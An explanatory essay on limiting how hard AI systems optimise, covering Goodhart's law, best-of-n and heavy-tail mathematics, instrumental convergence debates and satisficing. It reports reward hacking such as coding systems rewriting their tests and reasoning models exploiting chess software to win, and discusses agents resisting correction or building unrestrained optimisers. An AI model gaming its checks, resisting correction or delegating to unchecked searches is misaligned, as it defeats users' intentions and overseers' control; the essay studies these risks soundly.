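# Limiting how hard an AI system optimises, instead of relying on training before deployment alone

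## What it means to optimise hard, and where a limit can be placed

Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal well enough, without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Designers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI system, so they give it a measurable target. A system that pursues the target with moderate effort usually does roughly what they hoped, but one that searches much harder may find ways to score well that produce bad results. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed limiting how hard a system searches, in addition to training it to behave well.

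The *true goal* is what a system's designers want, which they usually cannot state in full. The *proxy* is the measurable score used in its place. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours options that score higher on its objective. Training exerts this pressure by adjusting a model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Searching through candidate answers after training also exerts it.

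*Alignment training* is the training that developers carry out before release to make a model's behaviour match their intentions, and it relies on proxies for those intentions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main varieties. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is then trained towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Other varieties replace the people with a second AI system, or with an automatic check such as a set of tests for a computer program. All of these methods lose information. A reward model reduces many people's context-dependent judgements to one number, and a set of tests checks the final result but not how the model arrived at it.

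*Reward hacking* is getting a high proxy score in a way that fails the true goal. Wang and colleagues' examples range from padded answers and needless agreement with the user to coding systems that rewrite the tests they should pass. The gap between proxy and goal remains after release. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a proxy and the user's intention, including whatever the user took for granted or had already ruled out, as the true goal. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, can then follow the prompt exactly without doing what the user intended.

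### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down when policymakers start using it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, but it stayed an informal saying until recently, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). In AI safety, Goodhart's law now means that when somebody optimises a proxy, it tends to stop tracking the true goal.

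*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising hard for a proxy can go wrong. In its basic model, a decision-maker accepts only options whose proxy score passes a threshold, and raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy equals the true goal plus noise. Options with very high scores tend to have had lucky noise as well as real merit. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone: height does go with ability, but the chosen players will fall short of what their height suggested. No inexact proxy escapes this. It is also fairly harmless, since with bell-curve noise a higher score still means a higher expected value of the true goal. (That reassurance depends on the noise. El-Mhamdi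 and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising the proxy can become harmful when extreme errors are common enough.)

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for extreme values of a measure leads to cases where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so a link between readings and damage that held in ordinary weather fails in a storm.

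In causal Goodhart, somebody acts to raise the proxy, but this does nothing for the goal because the proxy is correlated with the goal without causing it. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version for language models. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high reward then yields longer answers that are no better.

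Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The standard example, which may be a legend, is that British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Demski and Garrabrant add that these mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation power increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If bell-curve noise were the only problem, limiting optimisation would gain nothing, because the highest-scoring option would still be the best choice in expectation. The case for a limit therefore rests on the other mechanisms. The extremal and adversarial ones may not be visible while optimisation is weak, so a proxy that has worked well at the levels tried so far may fail at higher ones.

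### A proxy that helps and then harms

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, illustrates the pattern with a hypothetical model that can give only three outputs to a prompt.

| Output | Probability in one draw | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A is good, B is mediocre, and C is the hack, which has the worst quality but narrowly the best score. The proxy looks sound in everyday use because it correctly ranks A above B, C turns up once in fifty draws, and score and quality are positively correlated over all draws.

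Gans uses these figures to study training, but they serve equally well for a simpler procedure called *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here n is the optimisation pressure. Take n = 4. The procedure returns C if at least one of the four draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 0.078. It returns B only if all four draws are B, with probability 0.49⁴, or about 0.058. Otherwise it returns A, with the remaining probability of about 0.865. Expected true quality is therefore

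0.865 × 0.9 + 0.058 × 0.6 + 0.078 × 0.4 ≈ 0.84.

The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| n | Chance of returning C | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.587 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.623 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.630 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.637 | 0.47 |

Quality rises and then falls because two effects work at different speeds. Expected quality simplifies to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ. The last term is the expected loss from cases where every draw is B. It roughly halves with each extra draw and is almost zero by n = 8. The middle term depends on the chance of avoiding C, which falls by only 2% per draw but keeps falling. Extra draws therefore mostly replace B with A at first and A with C later. Quality peaks at n = 4. From n = 19 onwards, the selected output is worse on average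 than a single unselected draw, and quality approaches 0.4 as n grows.

The proxy score, meanwhile, rises at every step, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) takes a rising proxy score combined with falling quality on an independent assessment as the working sign of over-optimisation. Detecting it requires a measure of quality other than the proxy score.

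If C were ten times rarer, with A and B sharing the rest equally, the best n would be 8 instead of 4, and selection would not become worse than a single draw until n = 180. A designer who kept to n = 4 would lose only about 0.01 in quality. In this toy case, a designer who does not know how rare C is therefore risks less by setting n too low than by setting it too high. This is limited evidence about real models, which have vastly more than three outputs and may have many kinds of hack.

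Not every error in a proxy makes strong selection harmful. Wahi points out that a score which overstated every output by the same amount would still rank them correctly, so no amount of selection would do harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that selection brings to the top.

### Measuring the distance moved

The number of candidates describes pressure in best-of-n, but training has no such number. A measure that covers both is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which gives the distance between a system's behaviour after optimisation and its *base distribution*, the reference behaviour from which it started. If π₀(y) is the base probability of an output y and π(y) is its probability after optimisation, then

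KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words: for each output, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average the results using the new probabilities as weights. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large when outputs that were once rare become common. In the three-output example, best-of-4 moves the model 0.47 nats from its base and best-of-100 moves it 3.10.

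However, a model's distance from the base doesn't determine how much its true quality suffers. A model that always returned A would sit 0.71 nats from the base with a true quality of 0.9, while best-of-8 sits at almost the same distance, 0.75 nats, with a quality of 0.82. Wahi argues more generally that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting point, while a large one can go in a direction where the proxy remains accurate. A cap on KL divergence therefore limits how far a system can move from the base, but it doesn't rule out terrible outcomes within that limit.

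### Mild optimisation as an open problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, posed mild optimisation as an open problem in a 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues begin with a system told to make paperclips, which uses every resource and trick it can find to make as many as is physically possible. A finite target does not obviously help, because a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips may go to the same lengths to be certain that it has made 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults. The researchers wanted a system that would "try as hard as necessary but no harder", with plans clever enough to succeed with high probability but not as clever as possible.

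Engineers already limit optimisation in improvised ways. Machine-learning practitioners often stop training early, because a model that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data. Makers of computer games restrict how far ahead a chess program searches, so that people can enjoy playing against it. They want the program to challenge the player, but not too much. That goal is hard to specify, and limiting the search is a workable substitute.

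Beyond these cases, the agenda had no general way to measure optimisation, so it could not specify a penalty for too much of it. Sample counts and KL divergence fill part of that gap for language models, but each measures one process, not the total effort a system puts into a task. The agenda also suggested testing AI designs in video games with deliberate glitches, to find designs that score well without exploiting the glitches.

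The same agenda treats *low impact* as a separate problem from mild optimisation, though the two are easy to confuse. Researchers working on low impact look for a way to penalise side effects, so that a system building a house for a homeless family does not strip the neighbouring houses for materials. One proposal is to penalise the difference between the world the system predicts under its plan and the world as it would be if the system did nothing. Taylor and colleagues note that this also penalises the consequences people want. The system might lower its impact score by building the house and then keeping the family out.

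A low-impact system limits its side effects on the world, while a mild optimiser limits how hard it searches. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with the task of painting one car pink. A low-impact maximiser would paint the car and then try as hard as possible to shrink its other effects, down to the twentieth decimal place. In doing so, it would be likely to find even a subtle flaw in the measure of impact. A mild optimiser would be less likely to find one. The entry recommends combining mildness with low impact, because a plan that takes little searching to find can still do enormous damage.

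### Where to put the limit

Pressure can enter a system at several points, and a designer can try to restrict it at any of them.

- The amount of training. A developer can stop early, or can penalise movement away from the starting model. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, who argue that training can never fully instil what its designers intend, favour stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.
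- The size of the model. Maier and colleagues also suggest restricting what a model is able to represent, so that beyond some point further training has no effect. This is a blunt tool, because it removes useful abilities along with dangerous ones.
- The candidates or thinking time allowed in use. Best-of-n with a fixed n belongs here, as does the chess program with a shallow search.
- The planning horizon. If training rewards an agent only for results in the near term, it gives less encouragement to long schemes.
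- The form of the goal. A designer can ask for "at least this much" or "within this range" in place of "as much as possible".

A limit at one of these points does not make up for heavy optimisation at another. Gans describes training on a reward model as doing in advance the selection that a system would otherwise do in use. In the three-output example, training with a weaker and weaker penalty on KL divergence leads to a model that returns C nearly every time, on a single draw. Capping n at 1 would give no protection there, because training has already done the selection. Wahi describes another route, in which a system improves its score by revising the standing instructions it works from. Developers can cap the length of those instructions or the number of edits, but a single new line may change behaviour greatly.

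Limits that developers impose from outside a model also differ from mildness that the model has learned. A cap on candidates or computing time is part of the surrounding software, so it applies whatever the model's training has produced. However, it covers only the process to which developers attach it. An agent with access to other computers could run a larger search elsewhere or build a second system without the cap. The *Mild optimization* entry describes this as the central difficulty: delegating a task to an unrestrained optimiser may take very little effort, but a good definition of mildness would have to rule it out.

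Learned mildness is a habit, such as stopping when the task is done or declining to exploit a loophole. It is part of the model wherever the model is deployed, and needs no separate enforcement. But it comes from alignment training, which rewards whatever the reward model or the tests score as restrained, so it is open to the same doubts as anything else a model learns from a proxy. A shorter horizon or a bounded goal falls between the two. The developer fixes it in the training objective, where anyone with access can inspect it, but the model may still learn something else.

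## Why training before deployment may not be enough: the argument from Goodhart's law

Maier and colleagues argue that a developer would still need a separate limit on optimisation after good alignment training. Their argument combines standard results about machine learning with recent mathematics on Goodhart's law.

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective.
2. The objective never fully captures what the designers intend.
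3. Under strong optimisation pressure, the gap between the proxy and the true goal can come to dominate, so that a higher score brings no benefit or does harm.
4. Nobody can locate in advance the point at which this happens.
5. Capable agents gain from resisting correction, so developers who pass that point may be unable to go back.
6. Developers should therefore limit optimisation beforehand.

Most researchers would agree that training is imperfect and that objectives leave things out. They disagree about how large the resulting errors are and whether people could recover from them.

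### The gaps that training leaves

Maier and colleagues give the name *objective satisfaction assumption* to the belief that a trained model really does optimise its training objective. To see why it fails, let L be a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does at its objective across all the situations it will meet in use. The trained model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount with three parts:

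L(trained) − L(ideal) = [L(trained) − L(best fit)] + [L(best fit) − L(best in class)] + [L(best in class) − L(ideal)].

Here "ideal" is the best function of any kind, "best in class" is the best that a model of the chosen design and size can represent, and "best fit" is the model in that class that does best on the training data. In order, the three brackets are:

- Optimisation error. Training stops before it finds the best fit, for want of computing power or because the developer chooses to stop.
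- Estimation error. Training data are finite and often biased, so the model that fits them best is not the one that does best in the world. A vision model that learned about insects from nature photographs may come to associate insects with foliage, and then miss an insect on an unusual background.
- Approximation error. A finite model cannot represent every function.

The estimation and approximation errors cannot be negative, but the optimisation error can, although Maier and colleagues state otherwise. It is negative whenever early stopping improves a model's results on new cases. The premise still holds, because the total error cannot be negative and will almost never be exactly zero. But it is weak, since even a model that missed the ideal by a millionth would satisfy it.

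The objective also falls short of what designers intend. They cannot state everything they want, and there may be no single function to write down, because people disagree about what truthfulness or fairness requires and experiments find that even one person's choices are often inconsistent. Learning the objective from human judgements does not solve the problem, because the reward model has its own estimation and approximation errors. Maier and colleagues add that developers now train models in several stages with partly conflicting objectives, which makes it even harder to say what the finished model is optimising.

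All this establishes that a gap exists. It says nothing about the gap's size, or about what happens to it when optimisation gets stronger.

### Light tails, heavy tails and four outcomes

Maier and colleagues rely on two mathematical papers for that. In both, the proxy score is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. Stronger optimisation means a higher threshold that an option's score must pass, as in Manheim and Garrabrant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends heavily on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows.

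That probability falls at least exponentially fast if the tail is *light*, and more slowly than any exponential if the tail is *heavy*. Human height roughly follows a bell curve, which has light tails, so nobody is four metres tall. The usual example of a heavy tail is a power law, in which doubling x divides the probability by the same factor however large x already is. City populations roughly follow a power law, and a few cities are hundreds of times larger than a typical town.

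Suppose, for example, that half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are worthless, with a true value of 0. Each option's score is its true value plus an error that doesn't depend on whether the option is good. To score above 2, a good option needs an error above 1, while a worthless one needs an error above 2.

The first case is a light-tailed error, whose probability of exceeding x is e^(−10x). A good option is then e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to pass as a worthless one at every threshold above 1. More than 99.99% of the options that pass are good, however hard the search.

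If the error is heavy-tailed, with probability (0.1/x)³ of exceeding any x above 0.1, a good option is (m/(m − 1))³ times as likely as a bad one to pass a threshold of m. This ratio falls towards 1 as m grows.

| Threshold | Options that pass | Good options among those that pass (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,800 | 89% |
| 5 | 1 in 85,000 | 66% |
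| 10 | 1 in 840,000 | 58% |
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 51% |

Moderate selection works almost perfectly, but extreme selection does hardly better than picking at random. At a threshold of 100, an option can pass only if its error is enormous, and such errors are about equally common among good and worthless options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the same pattern for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, then falls sharply and ends at the level it had without selection.

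*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* sorts outcomes into four regimes by what happens as the threshold rises towards its limit.

| Regime | What happens to the goal | Conditions under which the results find it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error, the two independent |
| Benign | The correlation among top-scoring options fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum | Bell-curve goal and error, with the goal varying more than the error |
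| Weak | The goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error, the two independent |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Exponentially distributed goal, heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is low |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the words differently. They use "strong" for any case in which score and goal become negatively correlated among the top options, so they would apply it to the heavy-tailed example above. When goal and error are independent and both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. Among the top options, the score becomes an excellent guide to the goal if the goal's tail is thicker, but eventually becomes negatively correlated with it if the error's tail is thicker.

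Bell-curve errors can do harm as well, if they depend on the goal. For large thresholds m, the expected goal is about

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M),

where Var is the variance and Cov the covariance. If the error varies more than the goal and is usually high when the goal is low, the top line can be negative, and optimisation then drives the goal down without limit. But in that case the proxy is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so a developer could discover the problem with an ordinary sample.

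The strong regime is more worrying because it can follow a period in which the proxy works well. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses an example in which low-value options tend to have larger errors, so selecting for high scores means selecting for low value. The expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the selection threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. A tenfold rise in the threshold cuts the expected goal about a hundredfold when b = 3 and about a thousandfold when b = 4. The lighter of these two heavy tails therefore does more damage, contrary to the simple rule that heavier tails are worse. The damage can depend as much on which options have large errors as on how common those errors are.

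El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the goal falls without limit. The error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of its tail differs, and the tail is thickest for the worst options. A developer could measure the error's average and variance at each level and find nothing wrong.

Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy ignores. This goes further than the theorems. If a heavy-tailed error is independent of a bounded goal, extreme optimisation only loses the benefit of moderate optimisation. It does worse than random choice only if the large errors are concentrated among the bad options. There is some reason to expect this of reward hacking, because rewriting its own tests both raises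 a program's score and makes it useless. But nobody has shown that errors generally behave this way, and although not knowing which regime applies is a reason for caution, it isn't evidence that the worst one does.

### Looking for the breaking point

If developers could find the point at which a proxy starts to fail, they could stop before it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for power-law errors. Selecting a smaller top fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all options. By this rule, with a correlation of 0.9, developers can safely narrow the options only to about the top half. A correlation of 0.99 would let them narrow the options to the top 14%, and narrowing them to the top 1% would require 0.99995.

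The rule comes from a case with a bounded goal and does not carry over to others. When the error's spread is 1/256 of the goal's, the rule predicts trouble at around the top 1 in 256. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law distribution too, with the same ratio, the decline began only at around the top 1 in 4 million. A developer would therefore need to know the distribution of the true goal, as well as the correlation, to predict where the decline begins. Nobody can measure that distribution for the goals people set general-purpose systems, because nobody can write those goals down. This is good evidence that theory cannot locate the point in advance.

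The weakness of testing as an alternative is that testers usually examine a system under less optimisation pressure than it will later face. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is a hack that outscores everything else. A tester who reads 1,000 randomly drawn outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no hacks (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). But a system that draws 10,000 outputs and returns the highest-scoring one will return a hack 63% of the time. The test result is accurate for single draws but gives almost no information about how often the stronger search returns a hack.

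A tester can close some of this gap by testing at the optimisation pressure planned for use and judging the results by something other than the proxy. This works less well against adversarial Goodhart. An outside adversary has good reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the proxy. If the adversarial strategy comes from the system's own search, it will not appear until the search is strong enough to find it, so passing tests at increasing pressure does not show that the next increase is safe.

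Training examples can also fail to capture what designers want. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects, and must then make some. The designers want ordinary screwdrivers, but the system may make extremely tiny ones if those are cheaper and it still classifies them as screwdrivers. A classifier needs training examples that resemble the cases it will later judge, but a system that searches for whatever the classifier rates most highly will find strange objects that are rare in the training set. Adding strange objects to the training set helps only partly, because people find many of them hard to label and retrained neural networks still make confident mistakes on new ones.

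Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why optimisation leads to such cases. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. A strong search therefore tends to move towards the regions that the examples leave out, and so finds rare cases more often than random sampling would.

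Tests on fixed data also miss the ways a deployed system changes its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose user has a lasting taste, but whose current preference drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The proxy underestimates this drift. Although the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the system, the setting with the best proxy score achieved only 986 on the goal, against 56,539 for the best setting available. They call this suggestive rather than compelling evidence, which seems right, since the simulation has one user and an error they put in on purpose. It does show that choosing the setting with the highest proxy score can give a very bad result even when the proxy correlates well with the goal.

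### How large the errors have to be

A short proof sets a condition that the whole argument must meet. Call a rule for choosing actions a *policy*, and suppose that for every policy available to a system, the proxy M differs from the true goal G by at most ε. Let p be the policy with the highest proxy score and g the one with the highest true value. Then

G(p) ≥ M(p) − ε ≥ M(g) − ε ≥ G(g) − 2ε.

The outer two steps use the bound on the error, and the middle one holds because p has the highest score. A system that optimises the proxy as hard as possible therefore loses at most 2ε compared with the best it could have done. If the error is small everywhere, there is no need to limit how hard the system optimises.

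The earlier example with outputs A, B and C shows that a system can lose almost the full amount. Adding 0.02 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged and makes the largest error 0.26, so the loss can be at most 0.52. A maximiser picks C instead of A and loses 0.5.

The argument therefore requires large errors on some policies that the search can reach. Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), an essay from an AI safety company, similarly states that catastrophe requires a physically attainable score above which every state of the world is terrible for people. If only some high-scoring states were terrible, a maximiser might still end up in a good one.

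Whether the condition holds depends heavily on the system. If a customer-service program can only choose among a hundred replies that staff have approved, the staff can check every one, and there is then no need to limit how hard the program maximises. An agent that can write and run code has far too many policies for anyone to check. Sampling gives information about the average error over typical policies, but the proof requires the largest error over all policies. No amount of sampling from ordinary behaviour can establish the largest error without a further assumption about how the error varies.

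Capping the score, say at 100%, would not solve the problem, because the cap limits only the proxy and the goal can still fall very far. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if the goal has extreme values and the proxy does not, the extreme errors are the cases where the goal is extremely bad. For example, a program that passes all its tests but also deletes the customer's records scores 100%, and the error is as large as the loss of the records. So an agent with wide access to the world almost certainly has some available policies with very large errors. It is uncertain whether a search of the strength that people actually use would select them.

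Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives reasons to doubt this argument. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goals, and discusses an agent that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests, but that agent was a very simple system. A model that has learned from text on nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is not the goal, and Thorstad expects fewer kinds of such mistakes as systems become more capable and train on more varied material. He tried a well-known example of Russell's on GPT-4o, already far from the best model at the time. Told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the model listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

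This is some evidence that the crudest errors have become less likely, because a model can now fill in much of what an instruction leaves out. It is weaker evidence about systems that are optimising hard. A model's answer to a question about a terrible plan is the sort of behaviour that alignment training rewards, and the model in this case was not searching for anything. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models were told to beat a chess engine. Once the models judged that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. They surely had enough knowledge of chess to recognise that this wasn't what the instruction meant. Understanding what people want makes it possible to keep errors small, but the system must also act on that understanding when ignoring it would earn a higher score.

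### Whether capable agents would resist correction

If developers could always switch a system off and retrain it, they could usually recover from passing the breaking point. Maier and colleagues argue that passing it may be irreversible because of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's current goals and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Anything that lets people restrict a system also rules out some high-scoring courses of action, so on their account, optimisation favours systems that resist restriction. Developers cannot reliably train this tendency away, because "do not resist" is another intention that they would have to turn into an objective and then instil through imperfect training.

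Several philosophers have challenged this. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He grants that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice the rest to gain money or power that would help with some of them.

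Misalignment alone also does not imply catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would endanger no one. Thorstad argues that catastrophe requires much more severe misalignment, such as giving far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or valuing some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs everything else.

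Some researchers have tried to prove the point mathematically. In the best-known theorem, Alexander Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to reach valuable future states, and aim to show that most reward functions, in a certain sense, favour keeping options open. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. In his 2026 paper, he maintains that they, too, fail to support the catastrophic version of the claim.

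Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute one part of the thesis, the idea that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. They accept that an agent is better placed to achieve a goal if it keeps it. But they argue that rationality about means only requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so at no point is the agent irrationally failing to pursue a goal of its own.

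A reader of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post about that paper, replied that developers will plausibly build systems that judge possible futures by their present values. Such a system would count a future in which it had different values as a bad one, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. The reader thought such systems likely because humans are roughly like this, current AI systems seem somewhat like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. If the reader is right, the philosophers may be correct about what rationality requires while the prediction about AI systems still holds, because that prediction concerns what training produces.

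Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses formal decision theory to examine the claim that power is a convergent goal. He finds at least some truth in it, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

The critics' best point against Maier and colleagues is that training may not produce anything close to a true maximiser. Maier and colleagues partly support this point themselves, since they insist that trained models do not optimise their objectives. Thorstad's remarks about agents with many values apply less well to a true maximiser than to people, because strongly optimising a single score resembles pursuing one goal at the expense of others. Without instrumental convergence, Maier and colleagues' argument still gives developers a reason to avoid excessive optimisation,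 much as engineers avoid overloading a bridge, but it gives them much less reason to think that one mistake could be impossible to correct. Some reason remains, because an agent can do irreversible damage without resisting anybody, for example by deleting the only copy of a file.

### From limits on training to limits in use

Both remedies that Maier and colleagues propose, early stopping and smaller models, limit training. This fits their mathematics, in which optimisation means concentrating on the versions of a model that score highest on the training objective. The mathematics does not cover how hard the finished model searches when given a task.

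To justify limiting how hard a deployed system optimises, the argument must also assume that a trained model, or the software around it, can optimise some proxy harder than training and testing did. That proxy may be a user's request or a set of tests rather than the training objective.

The premise is true for best-of-n, because anyone can raise n after training. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on an online forum, argues for it in a less obvious case. Its hypothetical example is a text-prediction model with no memory, long-term plans or wish to affect the world. A user asks for a good way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. The model responds with a short program that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all of the code.

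In the essay, the user declines to run the program. If the user had run it, some of the resulting programs might have improved the others, recorded which approaches worked and spread to more computers. Together they could have become a powerful search for ways to get paperclips, even though the model never changed. The model suggested the program without any hidden motive, because it had learned to give effective answers and a program that searches is an effective answer. Limiting the model's training would have done little to restrain that search, unless it had made the model too weak to write the program.

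The story is a thought experiment, and its later stages are speculative. Its opening is now ordinary, since developers routinely let agents write and run code without asking a person first. So the premise looks sound for agents with enough computing power and freedom of action, and the rest of the argument applies to them too. The request leaves things out, a stronger search is more likely to exploit those omissions, and tests at lower optimisation pressure may not reveal the problem.

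Maier and colleagues recommend a margin of safety before the breaking point, but they also hold that nobody can locate that point, so a developer using either kind of limit could not measure the margin. The developer could instead keep to levels of optimisation pressure at which independent checks have already found good results, or look for a method of choosing actions that limits the expected harm wherever the breaking point lies.

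## Agents that aim for good enough: satisficing and target ranges

One way to limit optimisation is to change the goal, so that an agent has no reason to look for anything better once it has found something acceptable. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing* in the 1950s, when he was describing how people and firms choose. They rarely compare every option. They look at options one after another and take one that reaches their *aspiration level*, the outcome they regard as satisfactory. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) explains that Simon also expected this level to rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they do not.

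The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI agents could satisfice instead of maximising. Designers who follow this suggestion would probably have to fix the agent's aspiration level, rather than let it move as Simon proposed. A very capable system finds satisfactory options easily, so a moving level would keep rising until the system was close to maximising.

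A threshold that is too high may not restrain an agent, even if it is fixed. If the best option succeeds 90% of the time and the next best 80%, a satisficer with a threshold of 85% has to choose the best one, as a maximiser would. For this reason, *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) treats optimisation as a special case of satisficing.

### Ceilings, thresholds and first acceptable plans

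The simplest kind of satisficer has a maximum utility it can reach. *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But like the system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, this agent can always increase its expected utility by making success more likely. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999. If each check of the paintwork removes 90% of the remaining risk of failure, another check always helps, and the agent never stops checking.

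A penalty for effort would make the agent stop checking. If every check subtracts 0.001 units of utility, the third check is worth making because it gains 0.009, but the fourth is not because it gains only 0.0009. However, the designer then has to set a penalty for everything the agent might use up or damage, so the penalty term is one more proxy.

Another kind of satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold, say 0.95. This agent can paint the car with ordinary care and stop. But it can also choose a plan that uses every available resource to guard the car and succeeds with probability 0.99999999. The threshold doesn't favour mild plans over extreme ones, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it picks among the plans that pass.

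Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds. Taylor and colleagues point out that this works only if the agent finds easy plans before extreme ones. A clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success might first consider making as many as physically possible, and that plan could easily meet the target. Bostrom acknowledges this flaw.

The risk depends on the threshold as well as on the order of the search. Suppose 2% of the plans an agent thinks of are extreme, and all of them pass the threshold. If only 1% of ordinary plans pass, the first acceptable plan is extreme 67% of the time (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01)). If half of the ordinary plans pass, the figure is 4%. A strict threshold therefore makes an extreme plan more likely, even when the agent stops at the first plan that passes. Satisficing works fairly well when the threshold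 is lenient and the search mostly proposes ordinary plans. It then resembles a quantilizer, which draws at random from the better part of a base distribution.

### Why a satisficer may build a maximiser

A satisficer that can rewrite its own code or build other agents could also pass its threshold by becoming a maximiser or building one. This is a reliable way to get an acceptable result, because a maximiser with the same goal and abilities should do at least as well in expectation as the satisficer, unless other people react badly to its being a maximiser. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised this problem in a 2011 forum post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*.

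An agent with a simple threshold has no preference between plans that pass it. Suppose the threshold is a 0.95 chance of success. If the agent has a 0.96 chance by painting the car itself and a 0.9999 chance by building a maximiser to do it, both plans pass and the agent is indifferent between them. The danger is greater on hard tasks, because if the best ordinary plan reaches only 0.9, building a maximiser may be the only plan that passes.

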